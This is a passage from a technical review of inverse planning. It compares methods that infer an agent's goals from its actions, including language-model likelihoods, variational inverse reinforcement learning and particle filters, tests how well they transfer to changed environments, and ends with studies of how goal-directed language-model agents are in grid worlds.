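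They measured the share of an expert's reward that each imitator earned in simulated tasks, including a four-legged robot and two robot arms. Their method beat forward-backward representations in every environment, even when the older method trained on the expert's data. On one of the arms, its score was nearly perfect. The method also did better at imitating robots trained to run forward, jump or flip, after they added the body's height and velocities to the description of a goal. But the system had to explore and train in each environment before it could imitate anyone there.

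### Language models as action likelihoods

A language model can estimate the probability of an action without first being trained in the environment. Its training text describes what people do in kitchens and offices, so the model can judge whether someone who wants a wine glass is likely to open a particular cabinet. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *MMToM-QA* as a way to speed up inverse planning and built a test for it.

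The test has 600 questions about simulated people looking for things in apartments. Each question comes with a video and a written description and offers two answers, so guessing scores 50 percent. In one, Karen opens an oven that contains a plate, then closes it without taking anything. The test-taker must decide whether she wants the plate or a salmon.

The method first turns the video and text into a list of facts. It then gives a language model the current state, a possible goal and the places where Karen may think the object is. The likelihood is the probability that the language model assigns to her actual action. By this measure, opening and closing the oven was 1.32 times as likely if she wanted the salmon.

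Jin and colleagues fine-tuned small language models for this job on 20,000 examples from simulated videos. The fine-tuning took about 20 hours on one graphics processor. A planner had generated the behavior in those videos, so planning was still needed, but only before training.

Two later methods used the same test. The table compares all three with language models that answered the questions directly, using only the written descriptions.

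| Method | All questions | Goal questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 48.0% | 34.0% |
| LLaMA 2 (7 billion parameters) alone | 50.3% | 44.3% |
| LLaMA 2 with inverse planning | 60.5% | 48.7% |
| LLaMA 2 with inverse planning and fine-tuning | 70.5% | 58.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 61.5% | 51.4% |
| Scalable Bayesian planner (Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters) | 77.8% | 72.9% |
| Language-model-augmented inverse planning (GPT-4) | not tested | 67.5% |
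| People | 82.5% | 74.0% |

Inverse planning and fine-tuning each added about ten points to LLaMA 2's overall score. When it was also given the videos, the fine-tuned version scored 76.7 percent, while GPT-4V (a version of GPT-4 that accepts images) scored 44.0 and people scored 93.0. The simulator gave the method an advantage by supplying the exact outlines of objects and the person's exact pose. The language models in these comparisons date from 2023 to early 2025, and current ones may do much better on their own.

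Jin and colleagues also tested the method in two apartments it had not been trained on, with real people controlling the simulated person. It answered 77.0 percent of 120 questions correctly, compared with 48.9 percent for GPT-4V. On goal questions, the method scored 68 percent, down from 73 percent in the main test, but with only 60 such questions the difference could be chance.

Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, wanted to use much larger language models without the expense of fine-tuning them. Their scalable Bayesian planner fine-tunes a small model and applies the change in its probabilities to a large one:

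π(a) ∝ π_large(a) × π_tuned(a) / π_untuned(a)

For example, the large model might predict that a person who wants milk will open the fridge with probability 0.4 and a cabinet with probability 0.6. If fine-tuning changes the small model's probabilities from 0.5 each to 0.8 for the fridge and 0.2 for the cabinet, the ratios of new to old are 1.6 and 0.4. Multiplying the large model's probabilities by these ratios gives 0.64 and 0.24. After normalization, the fridge has a probability of 0.73.

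With video and text, this method scored 81.3 percent, about five points more than Jin and colleagues' method. In the same Bayesian calculation, the large model scored 69.4 percent without guidance from the small one. A fine-tuned model with only 8 billion parameters scored 75.7 percent, so fine-tuning for the task helped more than making the model 50 times as large.

The guidance helped most on questions like the one about Karen. The unguided large model got only 21 percent of them right, far worse than guessing, and the guided one got 77 percent. Jin and colleagues had seen the same weakness in GPT-4V, and suspected that it treated the objects in the container the person had just opened as the only possible goals. A consistent bias like this accumulates, since a person searching a kitchen opens and closes many containers.

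Zhang and colleagues write each true action probability as the language model's estimate plus an error, so an error enters the product at every step. They also gave language models planning tasks of increasing length in the household simulator. Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters became less accurate as the number of steps grew, but the 405-billion version kept its accuracy.

They also moved the questions to five unfamiliar settings, including outer space, a medieval castle and the Wild West. The guided model scored between 79.7 and 80.5 percent, slightly below its 81.3 percent in the apartments. These results are encouraging for inference in new surroundings, but like the test with new apartments, they don't show whether a goal inferred in one place predicts what the agent does in another.

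The third method, from *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, needs no fine-tuning. In its main experiment, an agent walks between rooms to choose one of three restaurants, and can see whether a restaurant is open only from nearby. The agent first walks toward the Japanese restaurant, finds it closed, and goes back to the Chinese one. A sensible observer would conclude that the agent likes Japanese food best and Chinese food second.

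GPT-4o judged the actions under each of 20 possible preferences, and the method gave the correct preference a probability of 48.4 percent. GPT-4o gave it 1.2 percent when asked for the posterior directly, and 11.9 percent when told to go through all the method's steps in a single answer. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the agent turned back anyway, the method's probability for this preference correctly dropped to 0.3 percent.

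A second experiment used ten different trips and seven language models. The method's answers correlated with those of an ideal Bayesian observer for all seven models, with correlations ranging from about 0.55 for the weakest to 0.94 for GPT-4o. The models' direct answers did not correlate significantly with the ideal observer's. Smaller models improved the most when a program did the arithmetic.

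On the MMToM-QA goal questions, the method nearly doubled GPT-4's score, from 34.0 to 67.5 percent. Accuracy rose from 2.7 to 80.4 percent on questions like Karen's, but only from 42.7 to 46.6 percent, still below chance, when the person had a false belief about where an object was. The researchers didn't run a separate test in unseen environments, but the restaurant task was in a sense already new to the models because they hadn't been fine-tuned.

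All of these methods require a lot of computation for a small environment. A model with 405 billion parameters performs roughly 800 billion operations for each word or part of a word that it processes, whereas value iteration needed only about 5 million updates to plan for one goal on the 10×10 grid. Asking about each hypothesis separately also takes 200 calls for 20 hypotheses and ten steps. Language models are more useful in places like a cluttered kitchen, where there are too many states for value iteration and nobody has written down the effects of every action.

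### Learning values from the demonstrations themselves

The networks described so far learned from simulated trips or text before the observer saw the agent, whereas in variational inverse reinforcement learning a network learns from the agent's own demonstrations. Variational inference replaces the exact posterior with a simpler distribution, such as a bell curve, and adjusts it step by step to fit the evidence. It is usually much faster than Markov chain Monte Carlo.

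The method of Bajgar and colleagues searches over Q-values instead of rewards. Its network returns a mean and a standard deviation for each Q-value, and a measure of how strongly different Q-values vary together. Training raises the probability of the demonstrated actions and penalizes rewards that are unlikely under the prior. The reward formula is difficult to handle because it contains the highest Q-value in the next state, and the maximum of several normally distributed values is not itself normally distributed. The method approximates this maximum by combining the actions two at a time.

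An earlier variational method, AVRIL, also avoids repeated planning, but it learns only a single estimate of each Q-value. Bajgar and colleagues compared the two methods on 100 random 8×8 grids, with five short demonstrations on each, and used a slow Monte Carlo sampler as the reference. The table shows how often a 90 percent interval contained a state's true reward, and how well the resulting policy performed on a scale from 0 (random) to 100 (optimal).

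| Method | True reward inside the 90% interval | Policy score |
|---|---|---|
| Slow sampler | 89% | 75 |
| Distribution over Q-values | 90% | 71 |
| AVRIL | 52% | −22 |

AVRIL was far too confident, and its policy was worse than random. The new method did almost as well as the slow sampler. It also learned from the raw screen images of two Atari games, scoring 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders. A leading imitation method that gives no measure of uncertainty scored 20.0 and 740. One training run replaces the thousands of planning runs inside a sampling loop, but in these experiments the network learned from one expert's demonstrations at a time, so it would need retraining for an expert with different aims.

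*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) uses a variational method to learn a reward from up to four kinds of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons between two trips, ratings, and moments when a supervisor stopped the agent. On small grids, training took under five seconds, compared with about 155 seconds for Monte Carlo sampling, and its policies were as good or better. But the method builds on AVRIL and keeps AVRIL's single estimate of each Q-value, so it may understate uncertainty as well.

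Baur and colleagues also changed the environments after learning the rewards. Keeping each reward fixed, they trained a new policy under the changed conditions and compared it with a policy that simply imitated the demonstrations. In a spacecraft-landing game, stronger gravity and wind severely reduced the imitator's score, while policies trained on the learned rewards held up much better. On grids where the agent's moves became more random, retrained policies held up well only when their rewards had been learned from several kinds of feedback. Many of those whose rewards were learned from a single kind deteriorated quickly, as the imitator did. Retraining therefore helped only when the feedback had determined the reward well enough.

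## Do the approximations keep the advantage of explicit goals when the environment changes?

Two things went wrong in the changed environments that Baur and colleagues studied. The imitating policy kept to its old actions, and some of the retrained policies pursued a wrongly inferred reward. The formula for predicting an agent in a new environment M′ has one factor for each mistake:

P(a | s, M′) = Σ_g P(g | data, M) × π(a | s, g, M′)

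An observer can carry over a wrong posterior, or it can plan wrongly in the new environment. Let P(g) stand for the exact posterior, q(g) for the observer's estimate of it, and π̂ for the observer's estimate of the policy. The error in the predicted probability of an action is then exactly

Σ_g [q(g) − P(g)] · π(a | s, g, M′) + Σ_g q(g) · [π̂(a | s, g, M′) − π(a | s, g, M′)]

The first sum comes from the posterior and the second from the plan. An outdated plan can cause a larger prediction error than having learned nothing about the goal. In the example with the moved wall, the exact prediction gave the step east a probability of 0.75. An observer who had learned nothing about the goal but planned on the new map would give it 0.43, and one who had the right posterior but used plans from the old map would give it 0.10.

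The first sum is zero whenever every goal leads to the same action, because the errors in q add up to zero. An observer can therefore hold a badly wrong posterior for a long time without making a bad prediction, as long as the agent stays where every goal leads to the same action. The error shows up in the observer's predictions once the environment changes so that different goals lead to different actions.

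### Planning again for every goal that remains

To predict well in the new environment, the observer must plan there for every goal it has kept. Ten particles with only two distinct goals among them require just two plans if the observer uses one policy per goal. The partial plans in the particles of sequential inverse plan search are useless on a new map, but the goals carry over, along with anything the observer has learned about how well the agent plans.

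Planning for each of 20 goals in each of 100 new layouts requires solving 2,000 planning problems. Keeping only the three most probable goals reduces this to 300. If the dropped goals have a total posterior probability of δ, dropping them changes the predicted probability of any action by at most δ. But the observer computes δ from its own posterior, which may be wrong.

The next table covers five approximations and three kinds of change. "Tested" means researchers made the change and measured the result, and "argued" means the entry follows from how the method works. Few of the tests cover the whole formula. In most tests, the observer inferred the goal from scratch after the change, or the system chose its own actions instead of predicting another agent's.

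| Approximation | New layout | New effects of actions | New set of possible goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded search | holds up (tested) | holds up if the observer knows the new rules (tested) | holds up once the goal is on the list (argued) |
| Few particles | fails if the filter has lost the right goal (argued) | fails if the filter has lost the right goal (argued) | needs new proposals (argued) |
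| Proposals checked by a planner | hold up in similar layouts (tested) | weights stay correct, but proposals may be poor (argued) | fail if the proposer can't express the goal (argued) |
| Unchecked recognition network | often fails in unfamiliar layouts (tested) | keeps applying the old rules (argued) | can't name a goal outside its outputs (argued) |
| Learned policy | depends on how varied its training was (tested) | needs retraining (tested) | works for goals like those in training (tested) |

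Bounded search affects both factors of the formula, since the observer assumes a search budget both when it infers the goal and when it predicts the agent's actions. On the map with the moved wall, an observer who assumes that the agent searches two cells ahead expects an agent seeking the key to go east, west or south with equal probability. An observer who assumes a budget of six cells expects it to go east with probability 0.787. A wrong assumption about how the agent searches can reduce accuracy even on a fixed map, as the wrong heuristic did in Block Words.

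Checked proposals have been tested on new layouts, including new block arrangements in Construction and a driving test with a fourth car. Zandonati and colleagues' robot came closer to the full formula, since it inferred a task in one scene and planned for it in others.

The entry for unchecked networks is based mainly on relatives of ToMnet, which predict movements and don't pass an inferred goal to a planner. Such networks can also do badly on a fixed map, as Doering and colleagues' network did at the end of the path.

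Learned policies have done both well and badly in new layouts. *Deploying Physically and Epistemically Compliant Agents* (2026) trained a policy to imitate a planner on floorplans with three to six rooms, and it still worked on floorplans with 8, 12 and 18. In *World Action Planner*, three methods for improving a robot's learned policy succeeded only 2.7 to 10.7 percent of the time after the researchers rearranged the objects, because the policy often aimed at the wrong positions. The policy that transferred was trained on many floorplans, which probably explains much of the difference. Both studies measured how well a system acts, but an observer that used such a policy to model an agent would make the same errors. Successor features have a similar weakness, since moving a wall makes their stored totals wrong.

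### Two goals and ten particles

A particle filter can lose the right goal even when the observed actions are not evidence against it. On the original grid, no number of trips from S can distinguish the goal of fetching the key from the goal of visiting the cell below the western gap first. If the two goals have equal priors, the exact posterior stays at 0.5 for each.

Suppose the observer has ten particles, five for each goal. After every trip it resamples in the simplest way, by drawing ten new particles at random, with replacement, from the old ones. In some rounds one goal will end up with six or seven particles by chance, and the next round will draw from that uneven set.

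One measure of diversity is the probability that two random picks from the particles have different goals. After resampling, the two picks are the same particle with probability 1/N, and so share a goal. Otherwise they are independent draws from the old set, and have different goals with the same probability as two picks before resampling. Each round therefore multiplies the expected diversity by 1 − 1/N, which is 0.9 for ten particles. After ten rounds, the expected diversity is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, of its starting value.

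| Rounds of resampling | Expected diversity | Chance that only one goal is left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 0.30 | 23% |
| 10 | 0.17 | 53% |
| 20 | 0.06 | 84% |

After ten rounds, the observer is more likely than not to be completely certain of one goal, without any evidence for it. The filter is right on average, because the two goals survive equally often over many runs, but an observer has only one run. The effective sample size does not reveal this problem, because all ten particles have the same weight.

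If the filter has collapsed onto one goal, the observer's forecasts on the old map don't suffer, because both goals predict the same steps there. After the wall moves, the agent goes east with probability 0.787 under the plain key goal, and west with the same probability under the goal with the detour. The correct forecast for east is 0.45, but the observer will forecast either 0.79 or 0.11, depending on which goal the filter kept.

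Using 100 particles would preserve about 90 percent of the diversity over ten rounds, but other remedies take less computation. One is to resample only when the weights have become uneven, as sequential inverse plan search does. This helps less in practice than in the example, because particles with the same goal can have good and bad plans, which makes the weights uneven and triggers resampling. Another is systematic resampling, which keeps the number of copies of each particle within one of the expected number. When all the weights are equal, every particle gets exactly one copy, so none are lost.

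The observer can also stratify the particles by reserving some for each goal and tracking each goal's total weight separately. This prevents a goal from losing all its particles by chance, but it requires at least as many particles as goals.

Merging duplicates works for longer lists. The ten particles become two hypotheses with a weight of 0.5 each, which leaves eight places for other goals. But the observer has to merge before it resamples, and resample only if more than ten different goals remain. Open-ended inverse plan search merges after resampling, which saves computation but can't bring back a goal that resampling has removed.

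Rejuvenation brings lost goals back. If each particle has a 10 percent chance per round of getting a new goal, drawn at random from the two possible goals, the expected diversity settles at about 70 percent of what independent draws would give. Each new goal needs a new plan, so rejuvenation takes computation in every round, even if the environment never changes.

An observer that keeps a record of the actions it saw can instead wait until the environment changes and then infer the goal again from the start. It has to repeat the planning in the old environment, but only once per change. By then it also knows the new environment, so it can deliberately include goals that lead to similar actions in the old environment but different ones in the new.

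These remedies restore the correct uncertainty, but the observer still doesn't know which way the agent will go. Lazzati and Metelli divide methods for choosing a policy under such uncertainty into three groups. Best-case methods pick any reward that fits the behavior and plan for it, as a collapsed particle filter does in effect. Worst-case methods choose the policy whose greatest possible loss is smallest, which can be too cautious. Average-case methods weigh all the rewards that fit, as the prediction formula does with goals.

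An average depends on the prior, and a prior that gives equal weight to every option may not be neutral. Lazzati and Metelli show that giving equal weight to every reward between −1 and 1 makes some policies more probable than others before the observer has seen anything. A list of goals has the same problem. If the observer lists five versions of the detour and one plain key goal, equal priors give the detours five sixths of the probability.

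### Tests with new obstacles

*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) adapts infant studies like the one with the jumping circle into a test for computer models. The test uses 3D animations of agents that walk, jump and climb toward objects. In most trials, the obstacles or the positions of the objects in the final video differ from those in the earlier videos. A model is right if it rates the surprising version of the final video as more surprising than the expected one, so guessing scores 50 percent.

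The planning-based model, BIPaCK, rebuilds the scene in a physics simulator. It infers how much the agent values each object and how strongly it avoids each kind of movement, and then plans a route in the new scene. The planner is approximate because it searches by connecting randomly sampled positions. Shu and colleagues compared BIPaCK with ToMnet-G, an extended version of ToMnet whose input lists the objects and obstacles.

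| Training | Planning-based model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| On every kind of trial | 96% | 90% |
| One type of trial left out, then tested on it | 94% | 65% |
| One whole scenario left out, then tested on it | 94% | 71% |

A single human observer scored 91 percent. The network was nearly as good when it had trained on the same kinds of trial, but it had partly learned shortcuts. It was right every time in some trials about preferences where the agent always moved away from the more difficult obstacle. In the trials where this cue was missing, it scored 57 and 67 percent. In one type of trial left out of its training, the surprising video showed the agent passing through a solid wall. The network rated the physically possible route as more surprising in 95 percent of pairs.

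The planning-based model also made errors at a low wall that the agent jumped over. It sometimes predicted that the agent would walk around the wall, because it had inferred the wrong cost for jumping. The planning was correct given that wrong estimate, so this error belongs to the first sum in the formula.

The planning-based model had an advantage in the comparison because its physics was built in, while the network had to learn everything from 1,920 training trials. Both models received the exact positions of all objects. Shu and colleagues suggest that training on a wider variety of scenes might help a network generalize. Networks have also improved a great deal since 2021.

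### When a goal disappears

Gandhi and colleagues' *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (2021) uses a similar design with simpler scenes, in which an agent moves through a maze toward objects. The model watches eight trials and then judges a ninth. The benchmark's neural baselines did badly on many of the tasks. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) used inverse planning to reach near-perfect scores on most of the tasks.

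Their model is hierarchical in that it infers lasting traits of the agent as well as its goal in each trial. One trait is how often the agent chooses each object. The other is β, how reliably the agent picks good actions, so the model learns to predict poor routes for an agent that has taken them before.

| Task | Inverse planning | Best neural baseline |
|---|---|---|
| The agent should seek the object it sought before | 99.7% | 48.3% |
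| Some objects are out of reach | 99.7% | 81.6% |
| The agent has acted inefficiently before | 96.6% | 73.8% |
| A barrier blocks the way to the object | 99.7% | 62.9% |

In the task with objects out of reach, the set of possible goals changes. The model removes the unreachable objects and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If an agent chooses three objects with probabilities 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 and the first is out of reach, the other two get 0.75 and 0.25. This works only when goals are removed. If a new object appears, the earlier trials contain no choices involving it, so the observer can rely only on its prior.

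Inverse planning again had an advantage because it received the state of the maze directly and knew the rules, whereas the baselines worked from images. On two control tasks, at least one baseline did slightly better. The scores also measure whether a model can tell a plausible trial from an implausible one, which is easier than predicting each step.

### When the rules change

In a more recent study, *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) showed people animations of an agent in a maze with four gems behind locked doors, and asked which gem it wanted. They changed the effects of the agent's actions by pairing the same animations with different written rules about the keys.

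The LIRAS method gives the written rules to a language model, which translates them into a formal model of the environment. An extension of sequential inverse plan search then infers the goal in that environment, using estimates from a limited search. For comparison, the researchers built a version that produces the same formal model but lets the language model guess the answer. The table shows how closely each method's answers correlated with people's. The last column shows how closely the answers from two halves of the participants correlated with each other.

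| Rule | LIRAS | Without explicit inference | OpenAI o3 alone | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A key opens one door of its color | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| A door needs two keys | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| A key opens every door of its color | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| A key opens a door of another color | 0.74 | −0.11 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The version without explicit inference did much worse even though it had the exact new rules. In one maze, the agent walked toward a blue key near gem B. When each key opened only one door, people and LIRAS rated gem B the most likely goal. When a key could open every door of its color, the blue key also gave access to gem A, and people and LIRAS rated the two gems about equally likely.

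OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, did about as well as LIRAS under three of the four rules, and newer models may close the remaining gap. LIRAS used a much smaller language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose answers correlated with people's at only 0.12 to 0.50 when used alone.

The study covers only part of the prediction formula, because LIRAS inferred each goal under the rules that applied at the time and was not tested on predicting what an agent observed under one rule would do under another. LIRAS also needed a clear statement of the new rules, which nobody provides when a lock jams or a floor becomes slippery.

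### Programs in place of goals

Predictions can also carry over to a new environment without explicit goals. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ROTE, a method in which a language model writes about 30 short Python programs that might have produced the agent's actions. For example, one program might move the agent right until it meets a wall and then down.

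ROTE treats each program as a particle. It assigns a probability of 1 − ε to the action the program would take and divides ε equally among the other actions. If ε is 0.1 and there are six actions, a correct prediction raises a program's weight by a factor of 0.9/0.02 = 45 relative to a program that predicted wrongly, so a few steps are often enough to single out the best programs. ROTE then runs the programs and takes a weighted vote on the next action.

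These programs don't have to contain a goal or a planner, but they can use the map. They can therefore avoid the problem in the first example, where the direct behavior model failed because it learned to turn left at S. A program that turns right whenever it meets a wall will still work after somebody moves the wall.

In the main transfer test, ROTE watched an agent for 20 steps in the Construction grid world. The researchers then moved the agent to a different grid, where ROTE predicted the agent's next ten actions using the same programs and weights. ROTE was less accurate than in the original grid but clearly outperformed all three alternatives: behavior cloning (a network trained to imitate the agents), a language model that predicted actions directly, and AutoToM, which combines a language model with Bayesian inverse planning.

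The next table shows the best result in an unchanged environment for each method that uses a language model. The grid-world results are for predicting about ten steps, and the household results, discussed below, are for predicting a single action.

| Method | Scripted agents in the grid | People in the grid | Language-model agents in a household |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROTE | 52% | 33% | 54% |
| Language model alone | 34% | 18% | 33% |
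| AutoToM | 20% | 16% | 5% |

The agents suited ROTE. Of the ten scripts the researchers wrote for them, seven follow fixed patterns, such as patrolling the walls or walking in a snake-like path, and three use A* search, for example to carry a green block to a corner. The researchers also asked the people in the grid to act out each script. An inverse planner whose list of goals contains only single destinations cannot properly explain an agent that patrols forever. It would need goals such as visiting the four corners in turn.

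ROTE's overall accuracy did not differ significantly from that of human predictors. It did better than people on some repetitive scripts, but people were much better at predicting tasks with a clear goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. People were also much better at predicting clockwise patrols, so clear goals don't fully explain the difference.

AutoToM was a weak baseline. It ran on three small language models and had no full planner to work out routes on the map. With two of the models, it scored zero in every test. Random guessing among six actions would be right about 17 percent of the time, so these zeros probably reflect unusable output, not bad inferences about goals. With the third model, it did little better than guessing. The results show that ROTE outperformed this version of inverse planning, but not how it would compare with an observer that has the map and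 runs A* for each goal.

ROTE's first prediction is slow because it has to write programs, but running them takes very little time, so its speed advantage over methods that call a language model at every step grows with the length of the forecast. A planner also does most of its computation before the first prediction, since a completed route or table of values covers many later steps. ROTE saves more computation over an inverse planner when the map changes, because it can run the same programs on the new map, while the planner has to plan again for each goal. This saving shrinks if a program has to search for a route.

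Jha, Huang and colleagues also tested replacing bad programs with new ones, as rejuvenation does. This improved early predictions when there were few programs, but made less difference when there were many.

### Predicting language-model agents in a household

The household tests used Partnr, a simulator in which a language model controls a robot that does chores. The robot sees only part of the house, and the observer receives a written description of that part. ROTE predicted the robot's next tool, such as picking up or exploring, with 54 percent accuracy. AutoToM's accuracy was 5 percent, about what random guessing among the 19 tools would give.

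This setting is harder and more realistic than the grid, but the methods had to predict only one action near the end of each episode, and didn't have to predict which object the robot would use. Each agent also stayed in the house where it had been observed. Forcing ROTE to describe these agents as machines with a fixed set of states lowered its accuracy from 54 to 44 percent with its best language model. Jha, Huang and colleagues suggest that inverse planning may be better suited to such cases, where agents pursue goals without knowing everything about their surroundings.

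### Do language-model agents behave like planners with a goal?

Inverse planning can predict a language-model agent only if the agent's actions roughly follow from a goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this condition with GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model that had to reach a marked cell on grids it could see in full.

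The agent mostly behaved as a planner would. It chose the optimal move 97 percent of the time on 7×7 grids and 79 percent on 15×15 grids, and this rate fell from 100 percent without walls to 67 percent in mazes. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the destination, made no significant difference. This is encouraging for transfer, because a policy tied to particular positions or directions would have done worse after these changes.

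However, the agent sometimes picked up keys it didn't need. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key and reached the destination. After the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the agent still picked it up in 17 percent of trials, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves were toward the key. When two equally short routes led to the destination and one had a useless key on it, the agent picked up the key 67 percent of the time.

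In this real case, only a change of environment can distinguish the two goals. An observer who had watched the agent only in grids with a locked door couldn't have known whether getting the key was a goal in itself, because every successful trip required it. An observer that considered only one goal, reaching the marked cell, would have missed the attraction to the key.

Some of the agent's mistakes may come from wrong beliefs about the map. Arghal and colleagues trained a second network to reconstruct the map from the agent's internal activity. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real map were optimal on the reconstructed one. But the reconstructions were blurry, and overall the agent's moves fitted them slightly less well than the real map.

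It is less clear how far ahead such agents plan. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) notes that studies of how language models plan their text have mostly found short-term planning. If they plan their actions the same way, an inverse planning model with a small search budget may describe them better than one that assumes they know the best route.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fitted a simpler model to GPT-OSS-20B's behavior in one 9×9 grid with a key and a door. The model assigns a value to each state and assumes that the agent compares only the states one move away. It predicted 45 percent of the agent's actions in held-out data, compared with 25 percent for guessing among four moves. When the agent had to choose without reasoning first, the model predicted 29 percent.

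In a related experiment, they interrupted the agent's reasoning at many points and checked which move it favored. In 77 percent of the checks, it favored a move that an optimal planner would choose. The two percentages aren't directly comparable because they come from different sets of decisions, but they suggest that an observer who plans for the stated goal could do better than one who learns state values from the agent's choices.

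Some failures can't be explained by giving the planner a different goal or a different belief about the map. In three cases the researchers describe, the agent walked into a wall although it had correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. A Boltzmann policy can only treat such a move as a random error.
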